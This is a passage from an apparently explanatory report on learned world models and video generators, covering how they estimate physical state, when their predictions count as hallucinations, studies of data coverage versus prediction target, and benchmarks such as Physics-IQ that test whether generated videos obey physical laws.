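Errors also come from estimating the state. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and points of contact uncertain, and that a small push can provide the missing evidence. But some pushes don't provide it. The mass cancels out of the sliding formula, so we can't use the slide to work out how hard the gripper has to push. If the gripper hides the cup at the moment of release and the camera system overestimates its speed by 10 per cent, the estimate of $\mu$ comes out 21 per cent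 too high. Unknown materials are even harder to handle. A rigid-body model cannot represent water sloshing in the cup, and fitting it to such a cup may produce a wrong value for friction.

Building in three-dimensional geometry guarantees less than building in known physical laws, but it requires less knowledge. Marble, a model from the company World Labs, generates a scene as a Gaussian splat, which consists of millions of small particles. These stay in place when the camera turns away, so a tower will still be there when the camera turns back. VentureBeat reports that users can load these scenes into standard physics and 3D engines. But the splat only describes shape and light, so someone still has to supply the masses and materials. The model also has to invent any surface that its input doesn't show.

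If a world model represents the state as a fixed list of objects, it can't predict an extra cup appearing from nowhere. But it also can't represent the pieces when a cup breaks, because they aren't on the list. Chen and Zhu describe SPARTAN, a model that learns which objects influence each other at a given moment, and PoE-World, which combines many small programs that each express one rule.

Conservation laws can also be part of the design. A network can learn a single energy function $H(q,p)$ of positions $q$ and momenta $p$, from which the model derives all motion:

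$$\dot{q} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot{p} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\dot{q} + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\dot{p} = 0$$

With exact integration, $H$ stays constant whatever the network's weights are, though it may not be the true energy. This suits a planet or a nearly frictionless pendulum. A sliding cup loses energy to the table, so the designer has to add a friction term, and $H$ is then no longer guaranteed to stay constant.

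Other systems only encourage physically plausible behaviour. RoboScape learns depth and the movement of key points along with video, and WISA adds physical information to a video diffusion model. This may reduce violations of physical laws in situations like those in the training data, but it doesn't rule them out elsewhere.

Designers can also leave the physics to a conventional simulator and use a generative model only for the pictures, as NVIDIA does with one of its Cosmos 3 models. A flaw in the video then can't change which objects collided in the simulation, although it could mislead a robot policy that relies on it. The simulator still needs a description of the scene, which may take a dozen numbers for a rigid cup on a table. For a wet towel, the description would have to include the folds, the stiffness and the amount of water in each part, but a camera captures only the top layer.

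## Is hallucination caused by predicting pixels or by gaps in the data?

Learned world models can predict events such as one towel turning into two. A simulator with a poor description of a wet towel may fold it wrongly, but it won't duplicate it. Researchers disagree about why learned models make these errors. Advocates of embedding prediction attribute them to the attempt to generate everything a camera would record. Others attribute them to gaps in the training data. If they are right, a model that predicts embeddings should go wrong in the same situations as one that predicts pictures.

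### What counts as a hallucination

Chen and Zhu worry about footage that breaks a law of the environment, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. They treat blurred textures and inconsistent lighting as mere faults of appearance. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a test. A prediction counts as a hallucination if, given the current state and action, it has negligible probability under the true dynamics, regardless of its error.

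Positions vary continuously, so the chance of matching any exact forecast is zero. Applying the test therefore takes a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a threshold $\delta$:

$$\Pr\big(d(o_{t+1}, \hat{o}_{t+1}) \le \varepsilon \,\big|\, h_t, do(a_t)\big) < \delta$$

The distance $d$ has to compare things like the cup's position. If it compared pixels one by one, every forecast of a scene with random noise would fail. The threshold also matters, because one of Chen and Zhu's examples, a tumour that shrinks without treatment, does happen, though very rarely.

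Suppose a push is equally likely to tip the cup left or right. If the model generates a cup tipping left and the real one tips right, the error is large, but the forecast was a valid sample of the possible outcomes. If $\varepsilon$ is five millimetres, a forecast that puts a sliding cup two millimetres from where it stops is an ordinary small error. A picture of two half-transparent cups fails the test, because no camera will record it. But it doesn't look like a real scene, and "hallucination" usually refers only to predictions that look real, so this is blur.

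Blur and hallucination are harder to tell apart in an embedding. An embedding predictor trained with squared error can put the randomly moving ball in the middle cell, where it never goes. This is a definite prediction of something impossible, and more data would not remove it. So at least one kind of hallucination comes from the training loss alone, and it affects embedding predictors that output a single forecast.

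The test does not detect wrong probabilities, which are a serious fault. A model like the one trained on the operator who knew which cups were full may show only possible outcomes, so none of its individual videos is a hallucination, but its plans may still be poor.

Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that no action could produce, such as a cup appearing from nowhere, from states that a different action would have produced, such as a cup sliding left after a push to the right. The leftward slide can look right to anyone who doesn't know which action the model received. A rollout's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so after one impossible step the rollout stays impossible, even if the later steps look sensible.

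### Three failures in one model

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) makes the main case for the data explanation. To control the training data and check forecasts against simulators, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recordings from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, navigation and arcade games. It contains 427 hours of video with every action and reward. The recordings deliberately mix expert policies, experts whose actions the team distorted, random actions, no actions, and people playing with a keyboard. They held ten tasks out of the main training set.

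Hansen and Wang used the other 200 tasks to train a model that closely follows Dreamer 4. The model has 350 million weights, about 100 million of them in the tokenizer. Hansen and Wang found that it can fail at three stages.

The tokenizer can encode the scene wrongly. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may reconstruct the image with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. The error therefore exists before the dynamics model makes any prediction, and the model then forecasts movement through the wrong maze.

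The dynamics model can also ignore the action. It could, for example, show the cup sliding left whether the robot pushes left or right. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among the examples in a batch. If this raises the prediction error by less than 10 per cent, they count the actions as ignored.

Finally, a rollout can show something impossible. In a rollout of the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play when a player scores.

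### Warning signals

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no labels and no extra training:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - E(D(\hat{z})) \rVert, \qquad u_f = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=K/2+1}^{K} \lVert \hat{z}^{(k)} - \hat{z}^{(k-1)} \rVert, \qquad u_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{z}_n - \bar{z} \rVert^2$$

The tokenizer residual $u_r$ measures how much the predicted code changes when it is decoded into a picture and encoded again. A code unlike that of any real frame tends to change. Flow instability $u_f$ measures how much the model's estimate of the clean code, $\hat{z}^{(k)}$, still changes during the second half of the $K$ denoising steps. Seed variance $u_s$ is the spread of $N$ forecasts from different starting noise around their mean $\bar{z}$. Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by $m$, the typical change in the code from one frame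 to the next.

They tested the signals on 9,000 held-out clips from the training tasks. They measured rollout quality as the gain, in decibels (dB), over a trivial forecast that repeats the last frame. A gain of 10 dB means a tenfold reduction in squared error. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this gain, so higher signals tended to accompany worse rollouts.

Seed variance can give a false alarm when the outcome is random. If the cup is equally likely to tip left or right, forecasts from different seeds should disagree, which makes $u_s$ high. The tokenizer residual could miss the wrong maze, because the tokenizer can decode and encode a maze from the training data without loss. But the residual was about three times as high on the ten unfamiliar tasks as on ten familiar ones (3.86 against 1.33), so hallucinations that the tokenizer could reproduce without loss were probably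 not typical.

Real footage seems to be harder. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained an extra network on recordings of a robot arm. For each small piece of a generated video's code, the network outputs a probability $q$ that the piece is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. Training penalizes the network by $(q-y)^2$, where $y = 1$ if the piece was accurate and 0 if not. If such pieces are accurate with probability $p$, the average penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is lowest when the network outputs the true probability, $q = p$.

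In one clip, the generated robot picks up a carrot that appears from nowhere, and the confidence map marks that region as doubtful. Across the test set, however, the correlation between confidence and error was only −0.37 for one version of the method and −0.17 for another. Mei and colleagues also tried 50 recordings with unfamiliar lighting, objects and backgrounds, and the maps still picked out unreliable regions. But they can guarantee correct probabilities only for data like the training data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover unfamiliar data, where most hallucinations should occur if gaps in the training data cause them.

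### Testing the coverage explanation

Hansen and Wang's three signals measure how much trouble the model is having, not coverage, and that trouble could have causes other than poor coverage. Hansen and Wang also compared the signals with simpler predictors of failure. Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a case with the failure above a case without it, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Predictor | Ignored actions | Departing rollouts |
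|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer residual, divided by $m$ | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability, divided by $m$ | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Seed variance, divided by $m$ | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Scene motion $m$ alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The number of frames predicts failures hardly better than guessing does. It is a crude measure of coverage, since a thousand frames of a swinging pendulum are nearly identical. Distance to the nearest neighbours is a fairer measure and predicts failures better than chance, but less well than the signals.

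Scene motion alone predicts departing rollouts almost as well as the signals do, possibly because of how Hansen and Wang measured failure. When little moves, repeating the last frame is hard to beat, so a decent rollout can still count as a failure. Dividing by $m$ raises the signals in these same scenes, so some of the correlation of 0.80 could come from the way failure was measured.

Changing the data is a better test of cause than correlation. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26 per cent of the training set and the 20 with the fewest only 0.7 per cent, so Hansen and Wang trained the model further while sampling every task equally. The change in sampling caused a small improvement in rollouts on familiar tasks, of 0.88 dB, or about 18 per cent less squared error. Rebalancing the data for the tokenizer only gave a gain of 0.42 dB, so the rest came from rebalancing the data for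 the dynamics model.

Rebalancing barely changed rollout quality on the ten unfamiliar tasks, which was −12.4 dB before and −12.5 dB after. The squared error was still nearly 18 times that of repeating the last frame. This shows that rebalancing is a limited remedy, but it is little evidence against the coverage explanation, because reweighting old mazes doesn't add new ones.

Hansen and Wang then collected new data. The computer rolled out candidate action sequences in the model, picked the one with the highest tokenizer residual, and executed it in the simulator. After training on 50 such recordings per task, rollout quality on the unfamiliar tasks rose to +3.0 dB. The planning score, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose from 0.276 to 0.325. With 50 recordings from experts or human players, the score reached 0.362. Acting at random scores 0.118. Each planning score comes from only three episodes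 per task, so a difference of 0.05 is uncertain.

Recordings of random actions raised rollout quality almost as much, to +2.7 dB, but lowered the planning score to 0.228. Hansen and Wang point out that goal-directed tasks use only a narrow range of states and actions, which random play may miss. Their planner also starts its search from a policy that imitates the recorded actions, which is a poor starting point when those actions are random. The planning scores therefore depend on this policy as well as on the world model.

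The clearest support for the coverage explanation comes from the tokenizer. When Hansen and Wang kept the old tokenizer and trained only the dynamics model on the random-action recordings, rollout quality stayed at −11.3 dB, so most of the failure on unfamiliar tasks lay in the encoding. Measured by how closely it reconstructed the original images, their tokenizer scored 38.3 dB on familiar tasks and 17.3 dB on unfamiliar ones. The tokenizer from the video generator Wan 2.1, whose training data were several orders of magnitude larger, scored 36.5 dB and 36.6 dB on the same two sets. Both tokenizers learned by reconstructing images, so that training objective cannot explain why only one of them failed.

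But every dynamics model that Hansen and Wang trained predicts codes, so their experiments can show that coverage matters but can't rule out that the prediction target matters too. The experiments also used only simulated tasks and don't show whether the findings apply to real robots or to much larger models.

### Do embedding predictors escape?

Alrasheed and colleagues looked for hallucinations in the embedding predictor DINO-WM. In one rollout of a simulated maze, the decoded pictures matched reality at first, but by step 17 they showed the agent in a part of the maze it never visited.

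Their detector, MEND, learns only from real transitions. The computer adds noise of scale $\sigma$ to the real next embedding, and a network learns to point from the noisy version towards more probable ones:

$$s_\theta(\tilde{z} \mid z_t, \sigma) \approx \nabla_{\tilde{z}} \log q_\sigma(\tilde{z} \mid z_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{z} + \sigma^2 s_\theta(\hat{z} \mid z_t, \sigma)$$

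Here $q_\sigma$ is the distribution of real next embeddings after the noise is added. Suppose the only possible next value of one number is 0, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. For a forecast of 0.3, the arrow is $-0.3/0.01 = -30$, and the correction moves the forecast by $0.01 \times (-30) = -0.3$, back to 0. A long arrow means the forecast is suspicious. The arrow's length in each of the picture's 196 patches shows where the problem is, and following the arrow corrects it.

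Alrasheed and colleagues tested this in two simulated environments, Wall and PointMaze. MEND ranked a bad prediction above a good one with probability 0.80 in Wall and 0.69 in PointMaze. It scored 0.71 and 0.87 at finding the bad patches, where guessing scores 0.50. The correction improved nearly every prediction but reduced the error by only 6.4 and 3.0 per cent. One reason is that some errors lead to another possible state, which can't be identified as wrong from the state alone.

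For these scores, the team labelled the half of the predictions with the larger errors as incorrect, rather than applying the paper's own definition of hallucination. Because this method always labels half the predictions incorrect, the experiment can't measure how often DINO-WM hallucinates. In a deterministic maze, where each action has only one possible result, a large error usually means an impossible prediction. If chance affected the results, the method would also label predictions of other possible outcomes as incorrect.

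MEND also doesn't use the action, so it should fail to flag a cup that slides left after a push to the right. The team tried a second detector, which infers the action from two successive embeddings and compares it with the real one. It scored 0.49, no better than guessing, because even the bad predictions mostly stayed consistent with the action.

Embedding predictors can also react to details that they should ignore. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, added faint random noise to the camera pictures that LeWorldModel receives, which changes nothing about the scene itself. They then rolled out the clean and the noisy version under the same actions and measured how far apart the forecasts ended up:

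$$\text{ACPC} = \Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \lVert \hat{z}_k - \hat{z}'_k \rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $\hat{z}_k$ and $\hat{z}'_k$ are the clean and noisy forecasts after $k$ steps. The real future is the same in both cases. By the triangle inequality, the errors of the two rollouts therefore differ by at most the ACPC and add up to at least the ACPC, so at least one of the rollouts has an error of half the ACPC or more. A low value guarantees less, because both rollouts can be wrong in the same way.

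The noise cut planning success by 75 percentage points on Push-T, 41 on steering an arm, 26 on navigating between two rooms and 22 on moving a cube. Training on noisy pictures recovered much of the loss. A low ACPC can also indicate collapse, since a constant embedding gives zero, so An and colleagues also check that the embeddings of different states stay apart. Without its protection against collapse, LeWorldModel was the least sensitive to noise of the models they compared, but only 7 per cent of the tested pairs of states stayed clearly apart, down from about 97 per cent.

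LeWorldModel can leave out noise, but its usual training pictures don't contain this kind of noise, so it couldn't learn from them which differences to ignore. This looks like another gap in the data, this time in appearances rather than actions. The study included no generative model, so it doesn't show which kind of model is more sensitive to such noise.

### When the data stay the same

Nam and colleagues gave some of their predictors the true positions of all objects instead of images, and had them predict the next positions. On new tasks that only required free movement, planning worked as well as before or better. On new tasks with contact, planning got worse, and rollout errors were often 10 to 1,000 times those on the original task. Generating pixels can't have caused these errors, because the predictors neither received nor produced any.

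How well a dataset covers a task depends on which variables affect the outcome. With 100 gripper positions, 100 cup positions and 10 possible pushes, there are 100,000 combinations. While the gripper moves freely, its next position depends only on its current position and the push, so only 1,000 combinations matter. Once it touches the cup, all 100,000 can matter. If the model has learned to ignore the cup when the gripper is far away, the same recordings may therefore cover free movement well but barely cover contact.

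More recordings of the same behaviour may not help. Suppose the next position is $y = s + 2a$, where $s$ describes the state and $a$ the push, and the operator always chooses $a = s$. Every recording then fits $y = 3s$, a model that ignores the push. Recording two different pushes from the same state rules this model out, because subtracting the results cancels the state and leaves $y - y' = 2(a - a')$. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) notes a similar loophole in the usual JEPA training, where the target already contains the effect of the recorded action.

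Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, did this by restoring a simulator to a saved state. Their hardest test was a square with four hidden zones in which the same action has different effects. LeWorldModel reached goals in another zone 35 per cent of the time. Its success rate rose to 38 per cent with 60 per cent more ordinary recordings, and to 48 per cent with 1,024 pairs of alternative actions, which added only about 0.5 per cent more data. This supports the coverage explanation, though the choice of data matters far more than the amount. Part of the gain came from an extra loss that compared the two outcomes in each pair, since training on each outcome separately gave 42 per cent.

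Wu and colleagues got an even larger improvement without new data by training an extra network to reconstruct the previous embedding from the next one and the action. This raised success from 35 to 61 per cent, and adding the pairs raised it to 68 per cent.

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. Its robot pushes small objects, and the recordings come from a script that mixes six kinds of manoeuvre without aiming for any goal. LeWorldModel succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. The team then also trained the model to infer the action from successive embeddings, much like PLDM's optional term. With the same recordings, success rose to 35 per cent. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the actions in the added task.

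Strohm and colleagues attribute the failure to how little of the picture responds to actions. Random actions changed 0.37 per cent of the frame per prediction step, compared with 0.64 per cent in Push-T, so the encoder could leave out the moving parts without increasing its loss much. Adjusting the simulation so that more of the frame responded to actions raised the original model's success rate from 0.5 to 53 per cent.

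Hansen and Wang's conclusion that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue" is therefore too strong. Where the data have a gap, several predictions are consistent with them, and the model's design and training determine which one it makes. Poor training can also prevent a model from learning information that the data contain. But these failures occurred in models that predict embeddings, so they aren't evidence that predicting pixels causes hallucination either.

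Some separate evidence suggests that the prediction target matters. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares two models of a moving point that share the same predictor design, one trained to predict future embeddings and the other future observations. The embedding model's advantage grew as the observations became noisier and the tasks required more planning steps, though the experiment measured planning success rather than hallucination. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares video-generating models whose tokenizers reconstruct images equally well. From the fourth predicted step onwards, rollouts were closer to the real video, as measured by LPIPS, when the tokenizer's training had also included latent prediction. A model can apparently benefit from predictable latents while still generating video.

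### Errors that nobody can see

Alrasheed and colleagues call errors in an embedding silent because people can't detect them until they see what actually happens. During development, this makes them more dangerous than errors in a video, which are visible and so easier to trace to missing data and correct.

Decoding the embedding helps only partly, because a decoder trained on embeddings of real pictures may turn an impossible embedding into the nearest ordinary scene. The engineer would then see a normal maze while the planner still measures distances with the impossible embedding.

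Being able to see the predictions matters less once the robot is running, because a planner may call the predictor thousands of times before a single push and nobody can watch all the results. The predictions have to be checked automatically, and Hansen and Wang's signals and MEND both work on latents, without anyone looking at a picture.

Visible predictions can also create false confidence, because a video of the cup sliding the wrong way looks as convincing as one of it sliding the right way. Embeddings avoid this problem because people can't watch them. They may also include fewer details that could be wrong, since a model that leaves out the curtain can't predict a second one. That advantage is small if the planner would have ignored the curtain anyway. During operation, errors in video and errors in embeddings seem about equally dangerous, because the harm depends on whether they change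 the plan.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The studies so far vary either the data or the target, or compare models that also differ in other ways. Nam and colleagues included both generative models and embedding predictors, and both kinds failed on their new tasks. But they measured each model's error in its own latents or pixels, so the sizes of the errors aren't comparable. A decisive experiment would vary data and target together:

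1. In a simulator, record an expert pushing cups. Then make a second dataset of the same size by restoring the same states and choosing the pushes at random.
2. On each dataset, train one model to predict codes and another to predict embeddings. Give them the same amount of computation and the same predictor, and let both generate samples, so that neither has to average over possible outcomes.
3. Restore new states of the same kinds, choose pushes that the expert would not have made, and run the simulator many times to find the possible outcomes.
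4. Read the cup's position from each forecast, and count the forecasts that are further than $\varepsilon$ from every possible outcome.
5. Repeat everything with leaves moving unpredictably in the background.

If gaps in the data cause hallucination, both models should hallucinate often after training on the expert's data, perhaps in 30 per cent of forecasts, and rarely after training on random pushes, perhaps in 3 per cent. If predicting pictures causes it, the model that predicts pictures should do worse than the model that predicts codes on both datasets, and the leaves should widen the difference. A difference that appears only with the expert's data would mean that what a model predicts affects how it fills the gaps.

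In the fourth step, the experiment first has to test on real frames whether a network can read the cup's position from the latents. If an encoder has dropped the cup, the network can only output a typical position, which may happen to be close to a possible outcome. The model would then appear to hallucinate less because it no longer predicts anything about the cup, so the experiment has to count missing information as a separate failure.

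## Do video generators learn physical laws or imitate examples?

A model that has learned the law behind its training data can make correct predictions even where the data have gaps. For example, a ball that rolls without friction keeps its speed, and anyone who knows this can predict the ball's motion without having seen recordings at every speed. Researchers can therefore test whether a video generator has learned a law by leaving some speeds out of its training data and then having it continue videos at those speeds.

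In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran this test in a two-dimensional simulator, where they knew both the physical laws and the exact contents of the training data.

### Speeds missing from the training data

The simulator produced videos of a ball moving at constant speed, of two balls colliding without losing energy, and of a ball falling while it moves sideways. Kang and colleagues made training sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million short videos for each kind of event. They trained diffusion models with 22 to 310 million weights on these sets. Each model receives the first three frames and generates the other 29 by predicting codes from a frozen tokenizer.

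At constant speed, the ball's position $x_t$ follows a very simple law:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + (x_t - x_{t-1})$$

Two frames are enough to apply the law. After the model generates a video, a program finds the ball in each frame, calculates its speed and averages the difference from the true speed. The program is inexact, so it measures an error of 0.010 even for the simulator's own videos. The largest of these models, trained on the most data, had an error of 0.012 on new videos whose speeds and ball sizes lay within the training range, which is practically perfect. Outside that range the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. For comparison, the balls in related experiments moved at speeds of 1 to 4 units.

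Using more training videos or a larger model didn't close the gap between error inside and outside the training range. The middle-sized model's error outside that range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million weights did no better.

Kang and colleagues also removed speeds from the middle of the range. When the training balls moved at either 1 to 1.25 units or 3.75 to 4, the model tended to shift a ball with a speed in between toward the speeds of one group or the other. When the team narrowed the gap but kept the number of videos the same, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Similarly, in collisions, the model coped with missing pairs of speeds that lay among the pairs it had trained on, but made large errors on pairs beyond them. These results suggest that the model can interpolate between examples that are close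 enough together, and doesn't just replay stored videos, but a law of motion would also have worked outside the range of the examples.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Real scenes differ more often in their combinations of objects than in their physical laws. In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues used eight kinds of object, such as balls, bars and a jar, which fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of the eight kinds, which allows 70 combinations. The team kept ten combinations for testing and trained a model with 456 million weights on some of the others. People then judged whether each generated video broke a physical law.

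| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The number of training videos also grew tenfold, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the table doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But the model made few mistakes on familiar combinations even with the smallest set, which suggests that more videos of the same six combinations would not have helped much. Model size mattered too. When trained on 60 combinations, a model with 90 million weights produced implausible videos of new combinations 24 per cent of the time.

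The six combinations were far from enough, even though they included every pair of object types. The model didn't need all 70, though. In simpler tests, it could also combine separate events. After training on videos in which either a ball or a square moved while the other stayed still, it correctly generated both moving at once.

### What "case-based" means

Kang and colleagues call the models' behaviour case-based, meaning that in a new situation a model follows the most similar training examples rather than a general rule. They give two main pieces of evidence.

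In one experiment, all training balls moved from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4 units. When the first frames showed a slower ball, the model tended to make it speed up. The team then added mirror images of the videos to the training set, so that half the balls moved from right to left. After this, the model sometimes generated a slow ball that started moving right and suddenly turned back, with nothing there to turn it. The mirrored videos obey the same law as the originals, so adding them would not have caused this error in a model that had learned the law.

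The first of these errors is more reasonable than it looks. Suppose a statistician knows that every ball moves to the right at 2.5 to 4 units, and measures a speed of 1 with a typical error of 0.1. The statistician should conclude that the measurement was wrong and the ball is moving at about 2.51. The training videos are equally consistent with "balls keep their speed" and "balls keep their speed, which is always at least 2.5", and the second rule fits the data more tightly. Minimizing training error therefore does not favor the more general law.

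The reversal is harder to explain by matching velocities. A velocity of 1 to the right is 1.5 units from the nearest rightward example and 3.5 from the nearest leftward one, so a predictor that did this would almost never choose the leftward one. The model must be comparing videos by something else. Perhaps a slow ball moves so little in three frames that its direction barely affects the match.

The other experiment tested which properties the model preserves when they conflict. The training videos showed only red balls and blue squares. When the first frames of a test video showed a blue ball, the model immediately turned it into a square, and it turned red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. The model had matched the objects to its examples by colour and changed their shape to fit. Further tests of this kind showed that the model was most likely to preserve colour,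 followed by size, velocity and then shape.

This order may partly reflect how many pixels each property affects. Changing an object's colour changes all of its pixels. Doubling a ball's width, as in the test of colour against size, quadruples its area, so three quarters of the larger ball's pixels are new. A ball and a square of the same width differ only at the corners, which make up 21 per cent of the square. Pixel counts are only a rough guide, because the models' loss applies to codes and not directly to pixels. If this explanation is right, the order results from the training loss, and a different loss could change it.

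### Comparing generated videos with real ones

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which videos the large commercial generators learned from, so it is hard to tell whether a test scene is new to them. Tests can show whether a model's videos obey physical laws in particular situations, but a good score doesn't show that the model would obey them in other situations.

The best-known test is Physics-IQ, which Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 events from three angles, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the way, then repeated each one and filmed it again. The generator receives the beginning of a video, usually with a text description, and has to produce the next five seconds. If it can't accept more than one frame, it receives a single frame instead of the opening clip.

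A program then marks the pixels that change from frame to frame. Three scores divide the overlap between the marked regions in the generated and real videos by their combined area. The first score is based on where things move, the second on where and when, and the third on where and how much. If each region contains 1,000 pixels and they share 500, the first score is 500/1,500, or 0.33. A fourth score is the squared difference between the pixel values in the two videos.

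Even the same event looks slightly different when someone repeats it, so the second real recording sets the standard. With $v_n$ for the generated video's score on event $n$ and $r_n$ for the second recording's, the total is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m} \frac{\sum_n v_n^{m}}{\sum_n r_n^{m}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big(v_n^{\text{MSE}} - r_n^{\text{MSE}}\big)$$

where $m$ runs over the three overlap scores and $N$ is the number of videos. Multiplied by 100, this gives 100 points to a generator that matches the first recording as well as the second recording does.

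In early 2025, VideoPoet scored 29.5 for physics, the best of eight models. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Realism and physics scores had no significant correlation across the eight models, though with so few models only a strong correlation would have been detectable. In one example, a burning match approaches a glass of water, and Runway Gen 3 generates a candle that appears from nowhere and catches fire, even though every frame looks good by itself.

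Sora scored low partly because it often cut to another camera angle despite instructions to keep the camera still. The scoring penalizes such cuts heavily, and Motamed and colleagues expected a version without them to do much better. They left out Veo 2, which wasn't generally available, and Luma, whose terms of use prohibit such tests.

### The 2026 audit of Physics-IQ

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the test and changed more than half of its samples. They found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 videos. Some prompts described the events wrongly, and others left out necessary details, such as how fast a ball rolls. They also added camera and style instructions in the format that each model's maker recommends.

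In 59 videos, the program had counted movement that had nothing to do with the physical event, such as movement of the apparatus. The team removed it from the reference. They also replaced the formula with one that gives every video equal weight:

$$s_n = \frac{1}{4}\Big[\sum_m \min\Big(1, \frac{v_n^m}{r_n^m}\Big) + \min\Big(1, \frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\Big)\Big]$$

The new formula penalizes pixel errors much more heavily. Suppose the squared error is 0.010 for a generated video and 0.002 for the second recording. The old formula subtracts 0.8 points, while the new one subtracts 20 of the 25 points available for pixels. In the audit, the prompts and the cleaned references changed the order of the six models, but the new formula did not.

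| Model | Original test | Audited test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

The new first place is less certain than it looks in the table. Wan 2.2 does better with the old prompts, and with them it also scores 34.8 on the audited test. The prompts matter even more for Sora 2. Under the original scoring, better prompts alone raised its result from 12.7 to 25.3, mainly because the camera moved less. At least one new prompt also reveals more of the answer, stating that a tennis ball hits a rubber duck when the old prompt only had it rolling towards the duck.

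The most worrying result is that Sora 2's score, with the original prompts and scoring, fell from 42.8 in October 2025, shortly after its release, to 12.7 in April 2026. The earlier score would have put it at the top of the table. Rädsch and colleagues repeated the test to check for a mistake, but they don't explain the drop. A commercial model's score therefore describes the service on the day it was tested, and outsiders can't easily check it later. The audit left out Google's Veo and ByteDance's Seedance.

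### Measuring the motion directly

Physics-IQ gives a video a poor score if it shows a cup falling to the right and the cup in the recordings fell to the left, even if both falls are possible. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this problem by measuring whether a video obeys a known physical relationship. The test has 40 tasks, including collisions, pendulums, reflections and melting ice. Eight models each made four videos per task, 1,280 in total.

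One task asks for a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at the height it started from. For launch speed $v$, angle $\theta$ and gravity $g$, the greatest height $H$ and the distance $R$ are

$$H = \frac{v^2 \sin^2\theta}{2g}, \qquad R = \frac{2v^2 \sin\theta\cos\theta}{g}, \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{\tan\theta}{4}$$

At 45 degrees the tangent is 1, so $H/R$ must be 1/4. Speed and gravity cancel, and so does the scale of the picture, which means that a program can measure both lengths in pixels. The score for an error $e$ is

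$$s = \frac{1}{1 + |e|/0.1}$$

If the ball rises 60 pixels and lands 200 pixels away, the ratio is 0.30, the error is 0.05 and the score is 0.67. A second score depends on whether the sideways speed stays constant, whether the ball accelerates downwards evenly, and whether the path is a parabola. This detects a ball that flies in two straight lines but happens to have the right ratio. The physics score is the average of the two scores, on a scale of 100.

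The ratio tests whether the video follows the prompt as well as whether it follows physics. If the ball is launched at 50 degrees and everything else is right, the ratio is 0.298 and the score is only 0.68. Because gravity cancels out of the ratio, a ball that moves as if it were on the Moon can get full marks.

A vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text, also rates from 0 to 100 how consistently the video shows the required objects and events. This rating, $C$, makes up 15 per cent of the total score and the physics score makes up 85 per cent, but the physics score counts only if $C$ is at least 80. For example, a video with a physics score of 70 gets a total of 71.5 if $C$ is 80, and 11.9 if $C$ is 79.

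The best model, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. No model scored above 39 on the throwing task. All eight scored above 93 on liquid levels in connected vessels, a task that depends mostly on a stable final picture. On free fall, the average was 26.6, even though every video passed the consistency check. The rating contributes 12 to 15 points to such videos, so the average physics score must have been only about 14 to 17. A ball that falls from rest covers distances in the ratio 1:3:5 in successive equal intervals, and the generated balls were evidently far from this ratio.

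Some low scores come from measurement problems, because a task usually gets zero if the program can't find what it has to measure. All eight models got zero for physics on melting ice that contains a stone, which could mean that no model handles the problem correctly or that the videos rarely show it clearly. Gao and colleagues tested the program on 480 animations that obey the laws, and these scored 97.5 on average. The program therefore works on clean animations, but generated videos are probably harder to measure. The eight models did not include Veo or Sora.

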